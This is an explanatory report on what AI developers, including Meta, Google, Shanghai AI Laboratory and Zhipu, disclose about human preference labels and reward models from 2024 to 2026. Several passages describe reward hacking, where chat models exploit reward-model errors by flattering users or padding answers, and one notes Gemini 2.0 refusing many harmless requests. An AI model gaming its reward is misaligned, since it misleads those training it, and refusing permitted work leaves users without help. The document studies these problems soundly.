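# What AI developers report about human preference data, 2024 to 2026

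## How preference labels are made and what a report can say about them

Human preference data are records of people judging one answer from an AI model to be better than another. Developers of chat models use them late in training. They first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training usually follows SFT. It suits qualities such as clarity or tact, which are easier to recognise than to define. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of quality are also often easier to collect than expert-written examples.

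A preference label is one such judgement. Annotators are people paid to write prompts, compare responses or edit them. Developers also prompt language models to compare responses, so some labels come from AI. Outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models as unknown.

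### From a prompt to a label

Llama 2, the model family that Meta released in July 2023, is the starting point for the reports of 2024 and after. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons by Meta's human annotators and describes how they made them.

An annotator first wrote a prompt, the message the model responds to. Two versions of the model then each produced a response at different temperatures, which control how random the output is. The annotator had to choose one response, with no ties allowed, and grade it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Annotation guidelines, which define what counts as a better response, differed for helpfulness and safety because detailed directions for making a bomb could be helpful but unsafe. Each record contains the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, the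 chosen and rejected responses, and the strength of the preference.

The chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown with it. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI's 33,000 training prompts for this stage could therefore have produced between about 200,000 and nearly 1.2 million comparisons, so a reported total is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether it counts prompts, rankings or pairs. Some preference scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while others have eight points and no tie.

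Meta collected its labels in weekly batches, each time using responses from its newest model, because a reward model (the scoring model that developers train on the labels) can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of responses absent from its training data. Responses from the model in training are called on-policy data. Public datasets that pool responses from many other models are easier to obtain, but Lambert cites research in which on-policy data made training more effective.

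People often disagree about which response is better. Two annotators choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, annotators agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. Taking the majority view of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from missed details or loose criteria, though discussion can also produce conformity.

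### What training does with a label

One use of the labels is to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to labels. It puts the probability that a person prefers the chosen response at σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is a score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

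−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the rejected response scored one point higher, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing because the loss depends only on the gap between them, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

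This loss ignores the strength of the preference. For Llama 2, Meta accounted for it by subtracting a margin from the gap between the two scores, with a larger margin for a stronger preference. With a margin of one, a gap of one point gives the same loss as a tie does in the plain formula, so training pushes the scores further apart. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 and that most developers reduce the label to a simple choice. The strengths are still informative about the labels. On test pairs for helpfulness, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they had marked one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had marked it negligibly better or were unsure. Chance agreement would be 50%.

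The developer can then use the reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to raise the scores. A penalty keeps the chat model near its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data. In a simpler method, rejection sampling, the developer draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the chat model on it. Meta used both methods for Llama 2.

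Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. Its loss is:

−log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response. The reference π_ref is the probability under a frozen model, normally the chat model after SFT, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to that reference. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen model. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, then with β at 0.1 the loss drops to 0.47. Pairs that the model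 still orders wrongly get the most weight in each update. Lambert describes a side effect in which the probability of both responses falls, the rejected one further, and says researchers are unsure what the model then becomes more likely to write.

Neither loss has a term for who chose the preferred response, so a developer can use the same formulas with AI feedback, meaning labels from a language model. A reader who learns only that a company "used DPO" or "trained a reward model" can't tell how many people, if any, made the choices.

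### What a reward-model benchmark measures

Developers test reward models on sets of responses that have already been ranked. RewardBench, the first public benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 prompts in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, and a model's score is the share of prompts on which it rates the better response higher, so guessing gives 50%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *RewardBench 2*. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. They chose to test accuracy rather than preference because preferences are subjective. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can pick out a factual, compliant or on-topic response, but it is little evidence of how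 closely the model follows annotators' preferences.

A high RewardBench score does not guarantee a good chat model either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores correlated with worse outcomes after RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's researchers considered the benchmark a useful proxy that does not always predict training quality. Training with their 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the chat model's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much steadier.

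*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing a response. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, how often these models chose the right response had a correlation of only 0.366 with later RLHF performance. A stricter measure that also considered the written reasoning had a correlation of 0.947. Both versions of RewardBench were still in use in mid-2026, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

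### Where people enter the pipeline

People can take part at five points, and a model can stand in for them at each.

| Point | What people do | What a model can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Annotators write them, or users supply them | Write new prompts from a few seed examples |
| Responses | Annotators write examples for SFT, or edit drafts | Generate the responses |
| Labels | Annotators compare responses | Compare or score responses as an LLM judge |
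| Guidelines | Staff write the criteria | Write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt |
| Checks on the LLM judge | People review some of its verdicts | Judge the same items independently, as a second opinion |

Developers combine human and model work in different ways. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model produces the label by choosing which of two responses fits a principle better. For the factuality questions in their benchmark, Malik and colleagues took prompts from real users' conversations with a chatbot and had two language models judge separately whether each response was accurate. They kept only the verdicts on which both models agreed, then checked examples by hand. "Synthetic data" could describe either project, so the phrase is of little use unless the developer specifies whether a model produced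 the prompts, the responses or the labels.

Developers can also move human work from one step to another. Meta's annotators wrote or reviewed 27,540 examples for Llama 2's supervised fine-tuning. The team compared the annotators' responses with the model's own on 180 examples by hand and found that the model's were often as good. It concluded that it could shift annotators' effort from writing responses to comparing them.

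### What a full disclosure would contain

A technical report is a paper, sometimes a hundred pages long, on how a developer built and tested a model. A model card is a shorter summary of one model. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* defines a system card as a document that covers an assembled AI system and the conditions in which it is meant to operate. The boundaries between these documents are loose. For example, Google's *Model Cards* encourages a flexible format, and Google attached its PaLM 2 model card to the technical paper.

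An omission from a model card is weak evidence that the developer has not published the information elsewhere. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, found in *AI System Disclosures* that the Llama 2 model card was considerably less detailed about training data than the card for the first LLaMA, but the Llama 2 paper spends many pages on annotation.

For preference data, a full disclosure would cover:

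- The number of comparisons, with the unit of counting.
- The number of annotators and where they live. Forty people in one city and four thousand in ten countries could produce datasets of the same size.
- The vendor that recruited them. Touvron and colleagues saw markedly different model performance depending on which vendor or platform had supplied the annotations.
- Their pay. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, but the cost to a developer is not the annotator's wage.
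- The annotation guidelines, preferably in full.
- Inter-annotator agreement, and how many people judged each item.
- Filtering, meaning which labels the developer threw away and why. Meta's safety data, for example, contain no pair in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one.
- The human share of the labels, where a language model supplied the rest.
- Whether outsiders can obtain the data.

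OpenAI reported much of this list in 2022. For InstructGPT, it hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selected them with a screening test, and published their demographics and instructions in an appendix. It reported 72.6% agreement among these contractors and 77.3% among a separate group who had produced none of the training data.

Developers release the preference data itself less often than they disclose other information about it. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Companies keep the data secret partly because they regard it as a competitive advantage, and partly because vendors' default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish it.

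## Google's Gemma and Gemini reports since February 2024

Google has two families of language models, Gemma, which anyone can download and run, and Gemini, which is available only through Google's apps and developer services. Google's descriptions of preference training for both families omit the number of annotators and comparisons, but they include details about the reward models and the growing role of AI feedback.

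### English-only preferences in Gemma 1 and 2

Google released the first Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google collected pairs of preferences from people, all in English, and trained a reward model on them using the Bradley–Terry formula. Google then trained the chat models against that reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper calls the algorithm "novel" but does not name it or give the reward model's size.

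The team already used AI judgements in this process. To choose the data for supervised fine-tuning, it had a larger model compare a test version's responses with a baseline's, in shuffled order. The judge used rubrics and lists of principles, and separate sets of prompts covered instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. During RLHF, a large model again compared responses with those of baseline models. The team used these comparisons to tune the training settings and to limit reward hacking, in which a chat model exploits the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. The reward came from human labels, while the LLM judge helped the team decide which training runs had gone well. This check can't catch errors that the judge shares with the reward model, so if both favour long answers, a chat model that pads its answers will pass.

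*Gemma 2* (2024) covers models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The preference data were still in English only, but Google oriented the reward model more towards multi-turn conversations. It also made the reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" (the chat model being trained). Taken literally, that means about 20 billion parameters for the smallest chat model and 270 billion for the largest. No Gemma model is as large as the second figure, so Google may have built the reward model from one of its closed models. Google does not say whether it did, or whether all three chat models shared one reward model.

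A large reward model raises the developer's costs but not the user's, because users run only the chat model. Google gives no reason for the increase. A larger model's reward may be harder to exploit, which would fit the steadier answer lengths that Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade team got from its larger reward model.

Google is less explicit about the role of people in this second report. It describes the reward model's training data as "labelled English-only preference data", under the heading of RLHF. The heading implies that people made the labels, but a model could have supplied some of them. Google took prompts, but not answers, from LMSYS-chat-1M, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. A larger "teacher" model wrote most of the example responses for supervised fine-tuning, and Google reused the prompts from that stage for RLHF.

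### Gemma 3 and averaged reward models

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three kinds of reward used to train Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters: weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, feedback from running code, and rewards for reaching the known answer to a maths problem. The code and maths rewards are verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks and need no preference labels. Google does not report the balance between the three. It also no longer describes the preference data as English-only. Gemma 3's training aimed partly to improve multilingual ability, but that alone doesn't establish that annotators compared responses in other languages.

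Developers average reward models to limit over-optimisation. As training continues, the chat model produces more responses that the reward model scores highly. Some are better answers, but others exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the score can keep rising after people would judge the answers to have got worse.

Google cites a method called WARM, for weight averaged reward models, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues published in 2024. The developer trains several reward models from the same pre-trained model, varying details such as the learning rate or the order of the data, and then averages them number by number:

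θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

Here θ₁ stands for all the parameters of the first reward model, and M is the number of models. Averaging two networks with unrelated starting points would usually produce a useless one, because each network arranges what it has learned differently. Networks that share a starting point tend to stay close enough for averaging to work. The averaged network gives a response roughly the mean of the separate models' scores, and it takes less compute than a panel of reward models because the developer runs only one network.

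Suppose that four reward models all rate response A two points above response B for its content, but one of them also adds four points to any response that ends by complimenting the user, as B does. Used alone, that model would put B ahead by two points, and the chat model would learn to flatter. Averaging the four models' scores reduces the compliment's effect to one point, so A stays ahead by one.

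If M reward models make independent errors of similar size, averaging them reduces the typical error by a factor of √M, so four models would halve it. Errors that all the models share do not shrink. If annotators favoured long answers regardless of content, each reward model would learn that preference from the labels, and averaging would not remove it. Averaging therefore reduces errors from random variation in training much more than errors from bias in the preference data.

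Google also averages chat models. For Gemma 2, it averaged models from runs with different settings. For Gemma 3, it used "improved versions" of three methods: WARM; WARP, which averages chat models; and BOND, which trains a chat model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. Google does not describe the improvements, so the published methods are only an approximate guide to what it did.

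Google also trained Gemma 3 using a large instruction-tuned teacher model. If Google trained that teacher on preference labels, which seems likely, those labels influenced Gemma 3 indirectly. Even an exact count of the comparisons in Gemma 3's own training data would not include them.

### What remains in the Gemma 4 report

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, describes "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3". Google says the main difference is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The section on instruction tuning does not mention reward models, preference labels or the mix of rewards, and the papers on WARM, WARP and BOND are no longer cited. It is therefore unclear which details in the Gemma 3 report still apply.

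The paragraph on filtering is almost unchanged. Google removes duplicates and examples that contain certain personal information, unsafe or toxic outputs, or responses in which the model misidentifies itself. These rules apply to post-training data in general and don't show which preference labels, if any, Google discarded.

Google has listed human-preference data among Gemma 4's post-training data, so the shorter account is not evidence that the company stopped using human labels. Nvidia, which hosts the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, lists the labelling method for the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

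Google reports more about the people who judge its finished models than about those who provide its training labels. For the first Gemma report, people compared Gemma with a model from the French company Mistral on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts. Version 1.1 of the 7-billion-parameter model won 61.2% of the time, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval from 59.3% to 63%. An interval of that width would correspond to roughly 2,200 independent judgements, or about two per prompt. Google's description of the training labels doesn't include enough information for a similar estimate.

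Google still relied on human judgement in 2026. Arena is a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In June, Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model was rated 1451 there, and the largest Gemma 3 model was rated 1366. Under the usual formula, that difference means people would prefer the newer model in about 62% of direct comparisons. These votes measure the result of training, not how many human preferences were used in it.

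### Human and critic feedback in Gemini

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the post-training data for Google's closed models as similar to the data for Gemini 1.5, the 2024 generation. The data consist of vetted instructions with matching responses in several media, human preference data, and examples of tool use. The report also says that Google increased the computing power it used for reinforcement learning and shifted its focus to verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards", which are judgements that a language model writes.

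The safety section has the most detailed account of preference labels, in its description of a method called "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback". Google gathers prompts from conversations between people and a model, or between two models, and generates a representative sample of responses. People give feedback on these responses, often by comparing several candidates for the same prompt, and Google trains a "Data Reward Model" on their preferences.

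The critic is a language model that Google prompts to grade responses against a rubric. Its grades are AI feedback and count directly towards the reward. The LLM judge in the first Gemma report had a smaller role, helping to tune and check training that used a reward based on human labels.

Google says that the reward combines the two sources, but it does not publish the formula. Suppose it took a weighted average, with the critic's share written as w. If the Data Reward Model puts response A one point above response B, and the critic puts B two points above A, then A's overall lead is:

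(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

Training favours response A if the critic has less than a third of the weight, and response B if it has more. Someone with all of Google's human labels still couldn't predict the outcome without knowing the weight w. The number of human comparisons is therefore a poor measure of their influence when a critic also contributes to the reward.

The critic also makes it easier to change the criteria. Google says that critics need no additional data and that it can revise the rubric offline, so new criteria can affect training before any annotator has applied them. Google calls the rubrics "pre-defined" and does not say who wrote them, though people may well have.

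Models do write some of the criteria in a related process, Google's automated red teaming. Gemini models try to provoke unsafe or unhelpful responses from the model under test, and other Gemini models judge the results. Policy experts supply some of the guidelines, and Gemini drafts others, which people review before use. Google says the process yields thousands of informative examples an hour and helps it build training sets quickly. People could hardly judge each example at that speed.

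In Google's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13.2% worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash on an automated measure of helpfulness and instruction following. Google acknowledges that the 2.0 models refused many harmless requests. It then focused on reducing these refusals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6% better than the 1.5 model. New human comparisons, a revised rubric or other changes to training could each have contributed to the improvement, but Google does not separate their effects.

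### From technical report to model card

The model cards cover this in only a few words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* mentions "human preference and tool-use data". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data" among the post-training data. "Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" appears in a list of safety measures, with no explanation of the critic or how its grades enter the reward.

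Google presents the Gemini 3 Pro card as more informative than earlier ones, and the card is more specific about where training data come from. The sources include public datasets, crawled web data, commercially licensed data, data from users of Google's products, data from Google's workforce and AI-generated synthetic data. User data can include people's interactions with the model, but Google does not say whether it turns users' ratings into preference labels or what the synthetic data consist of.

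Later cards often refer back to earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* directs readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach and safety policies. In the "Training Dataset" section of *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind states that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google lists 16 Gemini model cards dated between February and early November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon that it updated on 13 October. Readers may therefore have to go back through several cards to find a description of how a model was trained.

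### The open and closed lines compared

| Item | Gemma | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | People, for Gemma 1 and 3; not specified in the Gemma 2 account | People, often comparing several responses to a prompt |
| Number of annotators or comparisons | Not given | Not given |
| Language of the labels | English for Gemma 1 and 2; not given for 3 and 4 | Not given |
| Reward model | Bradley–Terry for Gemma 1, about ten times the chat model's size for Gemma 2, averaged for Gemma 3, not described for Gemma 4 | A reward model built on human preferences, of unknown size, combined with a critic |
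| Use of AI judgements | To choose data and tune training, for Gemma 1 | As part of the reward itself |
| Published criteria | Five categories of harmful content, for Gemma 4 | Six categories of harmful content and two principles of helpfulness, for Gemini 2.5 |

Google's reports on its downloadable Gemma models give more detail about reward models, but its best description of the labelling is in the report on Gemini 2.5, a closed model. Of all the Gemma and Gemini reports, that one also comes closest to giving annotation guidelines. Its two principles of helpfulness are to fulfil the user's request wherever policy allows and to assume good intent, so that any refusal is respectful. An annotator would need far more than this to choose between two polite, harmless answers, and Google does not publish the rubrics that its critic models use.

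Information about pay has also become harder to find. In the responsible deployment section of *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first generation, Google commits to paying all "data enrichment workers", a term that covers people who label data, at least a local living wage. The Gemini 3 Pro card contains no such commitment, no vendor names and no figures for inter-annotator agreement. Journalists have reported on annotators who work for Google through contractors, but Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists the company's data acquisition methods as not disclosed.

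## InternLM2 and ChatGLM in spring 2024, and what their successors report

Two Chinese groups published figures for their preference data within two months of the first Gemma report, which gave no figure for Google's. In March 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory reported up to 2.4 million preference pairs for its InternLM2 models. In April, the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University reported 221,866 comparisons for ChatGLM, Zhipu's free chat service, and described the annotators' work in much more detail than Shanghai AI Laboratory had.

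### InternLM2's conditional reward model

Different tasks call for different preferences, and a reward model trained on all of them together can confuse them. For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) instead describes a single "conditional" reward model. Before it scores a response, the developer adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that identifies the kind of task. The same response can get different scores under different prompts. The developer gives these prompts only to the reward model, not to the chat model being trained. It built the reward model from a chat model that had already learned to follow instructions during SFT.

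To test the idea, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model with and without the system prompts. The prompts raised accuracy from 68.3% to 75.4% on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and from 69.2% to 75.8% on a dataset of Reddit replies. They raised it by less than a point, to 73.2%, on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

The 2.4 million pairs cover dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, maths and formatted output, and record only which response was preferred. Where the laboratory gives this total, it does not say how many of the labels came from people. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the training data for the InternLM2 reward models as a mixture of human-annotated and AI-generated samples, but gives no proportions. The number of human labels could therefore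 be well below the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta reported for Llama 2.

The team also changed the Bradley–Terry loss so that easy pairs count for less:

−(1 − 2 × max(0, P − ½))² × log P

Here P is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. When P is 0.5 or lower, the formula is the same as the ordinary loss. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, P is 0.73 and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.09. If it scores one point lower, the loss stays at 1.31. This stops large numbers of easy pairs from dominating training, but pairs that annotators labelled wrongly also count as hard. In this example, the wrongly ordered pair has more than 14 times the loss of the correctly ordered one, compared with about four times under the ordinary formula.

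### Three rounds of online RLHF

The laboratory trained the chat model in three rounds of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and updated the reward model along the way.

Some updates were quick fixes for reward hacking. After each round, the team looked for tricks that the chat model had learned and built preference pairs from responses generated early and late in the round. Between 20 and 100 pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a given trick. A hundred pairs is about 0.004% of 2.4 million, so a few well-chosen labels can have a large effect. The team does not say whether annotators or its own researchers judged these pairs.

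The team used a slower process to improve the reward model in general. Professional annotators compared responses from the SFT model and from early and late stages of PPO. Labelling could not keep up with training, so the team began each experiment with the human labels it already had. Those labels might not cover responses from the current round, even though the process was meant to keep the reward model up to date.

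RLHF raised the 20-billion-parameter model's win rate from 8.0% to 21.8% on the English benchmark AlpacaEval and from 15.2% to 31.4% on the Chinese benchmark CompassArena. GPT-4 Turbo judged both. The model's score fell from 48.7 to 42.2 on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as keyword limits. None of the laboratory's alignment benchmarks used human judges.

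### How Zhipu's annotators compared responses

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes Zhipu's pipeline, starting with the choice of prompts. The company collected prompts to reflect real uses and sorted them by intention. A classifier then screened out prompts that were unclear or impossible to answer, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number.

Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and chose the better one overall. To judge helpfulness, they considered whether a response met every requirement, gave accurate and valuable information, and was logically consistent. Grammatical errors and unexpected mixing of Chinese and English counted against a response. To judge safety, they looked for harmful or toxic content and for anything that might provoke controversy. Meta had given its annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, whereas Zhipu asked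 for a single choice. Hou and colleagues give no rule for pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer.

The conversations averaged 2.4 turns. The average lengths of the earlier turns, the prompt and two responses add up to about 950 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an annotator to read per comparison. The source of the responses is less clear. Hou and colleagues say in their introduction that Zhipu's SFT model wrote both, but in their data section that the company used various chat models. Only the first would give the reward model data close to on-policy.

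Zhipu then removed ties and cycles from the labels. In a cycle, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no set of scores can fit all three choices. The paper does not report the share of labels in cycles, which would be a rough measure of the annotators' consistency. It also omits inter-annotator agreement, the number of annotators and their pay, and it gives few details about the platform they worked on.

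### Removing the preference for length

To stop the reward model from learning people's preference for longer answers, Zhipu sorted the pairs of responses into buckets by their difference in length. Within each bucket, it balanced the pairs in which the longer response won against those in which the shorter one won.

Suppose a bucket holds 1,000 pairs and the longer response won 700 of them. A reward model that always chose the longer response would be right 70% of the time. If the developer discarded 400 of those 700 pairs, the longer and shorter responses would each win 300, so this shortcut would be right half the time and training would no longer favour it. But the developer would lose 400 human labels, some of which might reflect a good reason for preferring the longer response. Hou and colleagues do not say whether Zhipu balanced its buckets by discarding pairs or by repeating them.

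Responses mostly grew longer despite the balancing. The 32-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 306 tokens after SFT to 380 after PPO and 411 after DPO. For the 6-billion-parameter model, PPO shortened responses slightly, but DPO lengthened them from 255 tokens to 428. Hou and colleagues do not report a run without balancing, so the size of its effect on length is unknown.

Zhipu's use of DPO also differed from the original method. The reward model helped select the preferred and rejected responses, so people influenced this training indirectly, through the reward model.

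### The gain over the SFT model

In the main human test, annotators compared the PPO and SFT versions of the 32-billion-parameter model on 400 Chinese instructions. Two people judged each pair and could declare a tie. The PPO version won 30% of the comparisons, the SFT version won 15%, and 55% were ties. The paper's abstract describes this 15-percentage-point difference as 15% more wins. Counting each tie as half a win, the PPO version scored 57.5%.

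The gain was largest in creative writing, followed by role-play and knowledge questions. The PPO model won 40% of comparisons and lost 8% in creative writing, but won 16% and lost 14% in maths. Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences capture style and formatting better than careful reasoning.

The reward model behind these gains agreed with human choices on only 65% of test pairs, and the 6-billion-parameter version agreed on 59%. Knowing how often annotators agreed with each other would show how much room there was to improve.

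### Human and AI feedback in GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

Zhipu's next models combined annotators' judgements with other rewards. *GLM-4.5* (2025) divides post-training into stages for reasoning, agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and general ability. The general stage combines automatic rules, human feedback and AI feedback.

For the broadest part of this stage, Zhipu trained the chat model on about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories, using both human and AI feedback. The human feedback came from a reward model trained on comparisons by annotators, who considered several qualities, including instruction following, safety and factual correctness. For the AI feedback, a model scored responses against one of two kinds of rubric, depending on whether the prompt had an objectively correct answer. Zhipu combined the two sources but does not publish the weight given to each, so the influence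 of the human labels is as hard to judge as it is for Gemini 2.5. Zhipu's account of this stage also does not give the number of comparisons.

A separate part of the training covered complicated instructions and combined fixed rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques. Zhipu saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in roughly the first 1,000 training steps.

People also judged the finished model. For 660 prompts, an evaluator saw responses from GLM-4.5 and two competitors in random order and scored each from 0 to 10. GLM-4.5 averaged 8.66 on the English prompts, against 8.62 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Zhipu had the same person score all the responses in a batch to keep the standards consistent, but this also means that the 0.04 lead could reflect one person's taste.

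*GLM-5* (February 2026) describes a different mix of reward sources for general training: rules, generative reward models, and outcome reward models, which score a finished response. Zhipu considers outcome reward models efficient but easier to exploit than generative ones, which it considers less consistent. The paper does not describe the data used to train either kind of reward model, so annotators' comparisons may still have contributed.

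The human contribution that Zhipu does describe is a set of responses written by experts to serve as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", because training only on model-written responses tended to make the chat model verbose and formulaic. Meta had concluded from Llama 2 that annotators' time was better spent comparing responses than writing them. Zhipu's account implies that it brought human writing back because comparisons between two model-written answers cannot reward a style that neither answer has. Zhipu does not explain how the anchors enter the reward or how many there were.

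Zhipu also worked with unnamed outside annotation vendors to develop maths and science problems. These problems are used in a separate stage where judge models or other evaluation systems mark answers right or wrong, so they are human-made prompts, not preference labels.

A newer version, GLM-5.3, kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and improved mainly through more post-training, according to *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication 钛媒体. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) covers the next version, released in November.

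### POLAR, a reward model that first learns to tell models apart

In 2025, the InternLM team used a different method, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), which begins with comparisons that don't require a person or an LLM to judge quality. A "policy" here is a language model that produces responses.

The developer takes the opening of a text and picks two language models at random. Model A writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and model B writes one, B₁. The reward model sees A₁ as a reference and learns to give A₂ a higher score than B₁:

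−log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁) )

The developer knows the correct choice from the start because it knows which model wrote each continuation. The responses are synthetic, and the labels record authorship rather than preference, so B₁ may well be the better text. Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens this way, using 106 openly available models and 78 intermediate versions of another model.

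The second stage uses human preferences. People ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts, most of them from public preference datasets. The best response became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst, so the loss uses only one of the three pairs in each ranking. The annotators were company staff with relevant expertise, on standard salaries. Dou and colleagues do not name the company. For the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the first stage took about 175 hours on 912 graphics processors, and the second took about half an hour on 16.

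The human stage still made a large difference, raising the 1.8-billion-parameter version's score on a test of human preferences from 66.3% to 74.0%. The best older reward model in the same comparison, with 27 billion parameters, scored 72.4% but did better than POLAR on harmlessness. The larger POLAR model made its biggest gains in science and technical subjects, where it scored 81.0% against 54.8% for the best competitor, and in creative writing, with 85.5% against 57.9%.

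Dou and colleagues then used POLAR to train existing chat models, and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.4 to 56.3, and Qwen2.5 32B from 64.5 to 70.5. Their tests with InternLM3 8B make it possible to separate the causes:

| Training of InternLM3 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.5 |
| With an ordinary reward model built on the 150,000 human rankings | 59.7 |
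| With reference answers added, but no pre-training on authorship | 60.8 |
| With the full POLAR method | 63.2 |

Almost half of the total gain came from training an ordinary reward model on the human rankings. That model also beat the older InternLM2 reward model of the same size, which scored 57.8 after training on 16 times as many samples. The two started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that more samples mean better data.

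POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt during reinforcement learning. The team collected references for 1.25 million prompts from OpenAI and DeepSeek models, with no human annotators. The chat model therefore learns to give answers like those from the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, as judged by a reward model that people have adjusted. The drawback is that a correct answer can score poorly when it is structured differently from the reference. In one of the paper's examples, the reference answered in one sentence how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". A reworded correct answer scored −1.3, but a correct answer that spelled out the word first scored −6.5, closer to the wrong answers at around −10.

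### What the successors kept and dropped

The following table compares the accounts of preference training in the two lines.

| Item | ChatGLM, 2024 | GLM-4.5, 2025 | GLM-5, 2026 | InternLM2, 2024 | POLAR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 221,866 comparisons | Not given | Not given | Up to 2.4 million pairs | 150,000 rankings |
| Source of the labels | Annotators | Annotators, plus AI feedback | Not specified | People and AI, in unknown proportions | Salaried staff |
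| Criteria for annotators | Helpfulness and safety, with explanations | Three examples | Not given | Not given | Preference and adherence to instructions |
| Filtering of labels | Ties and cycles | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |

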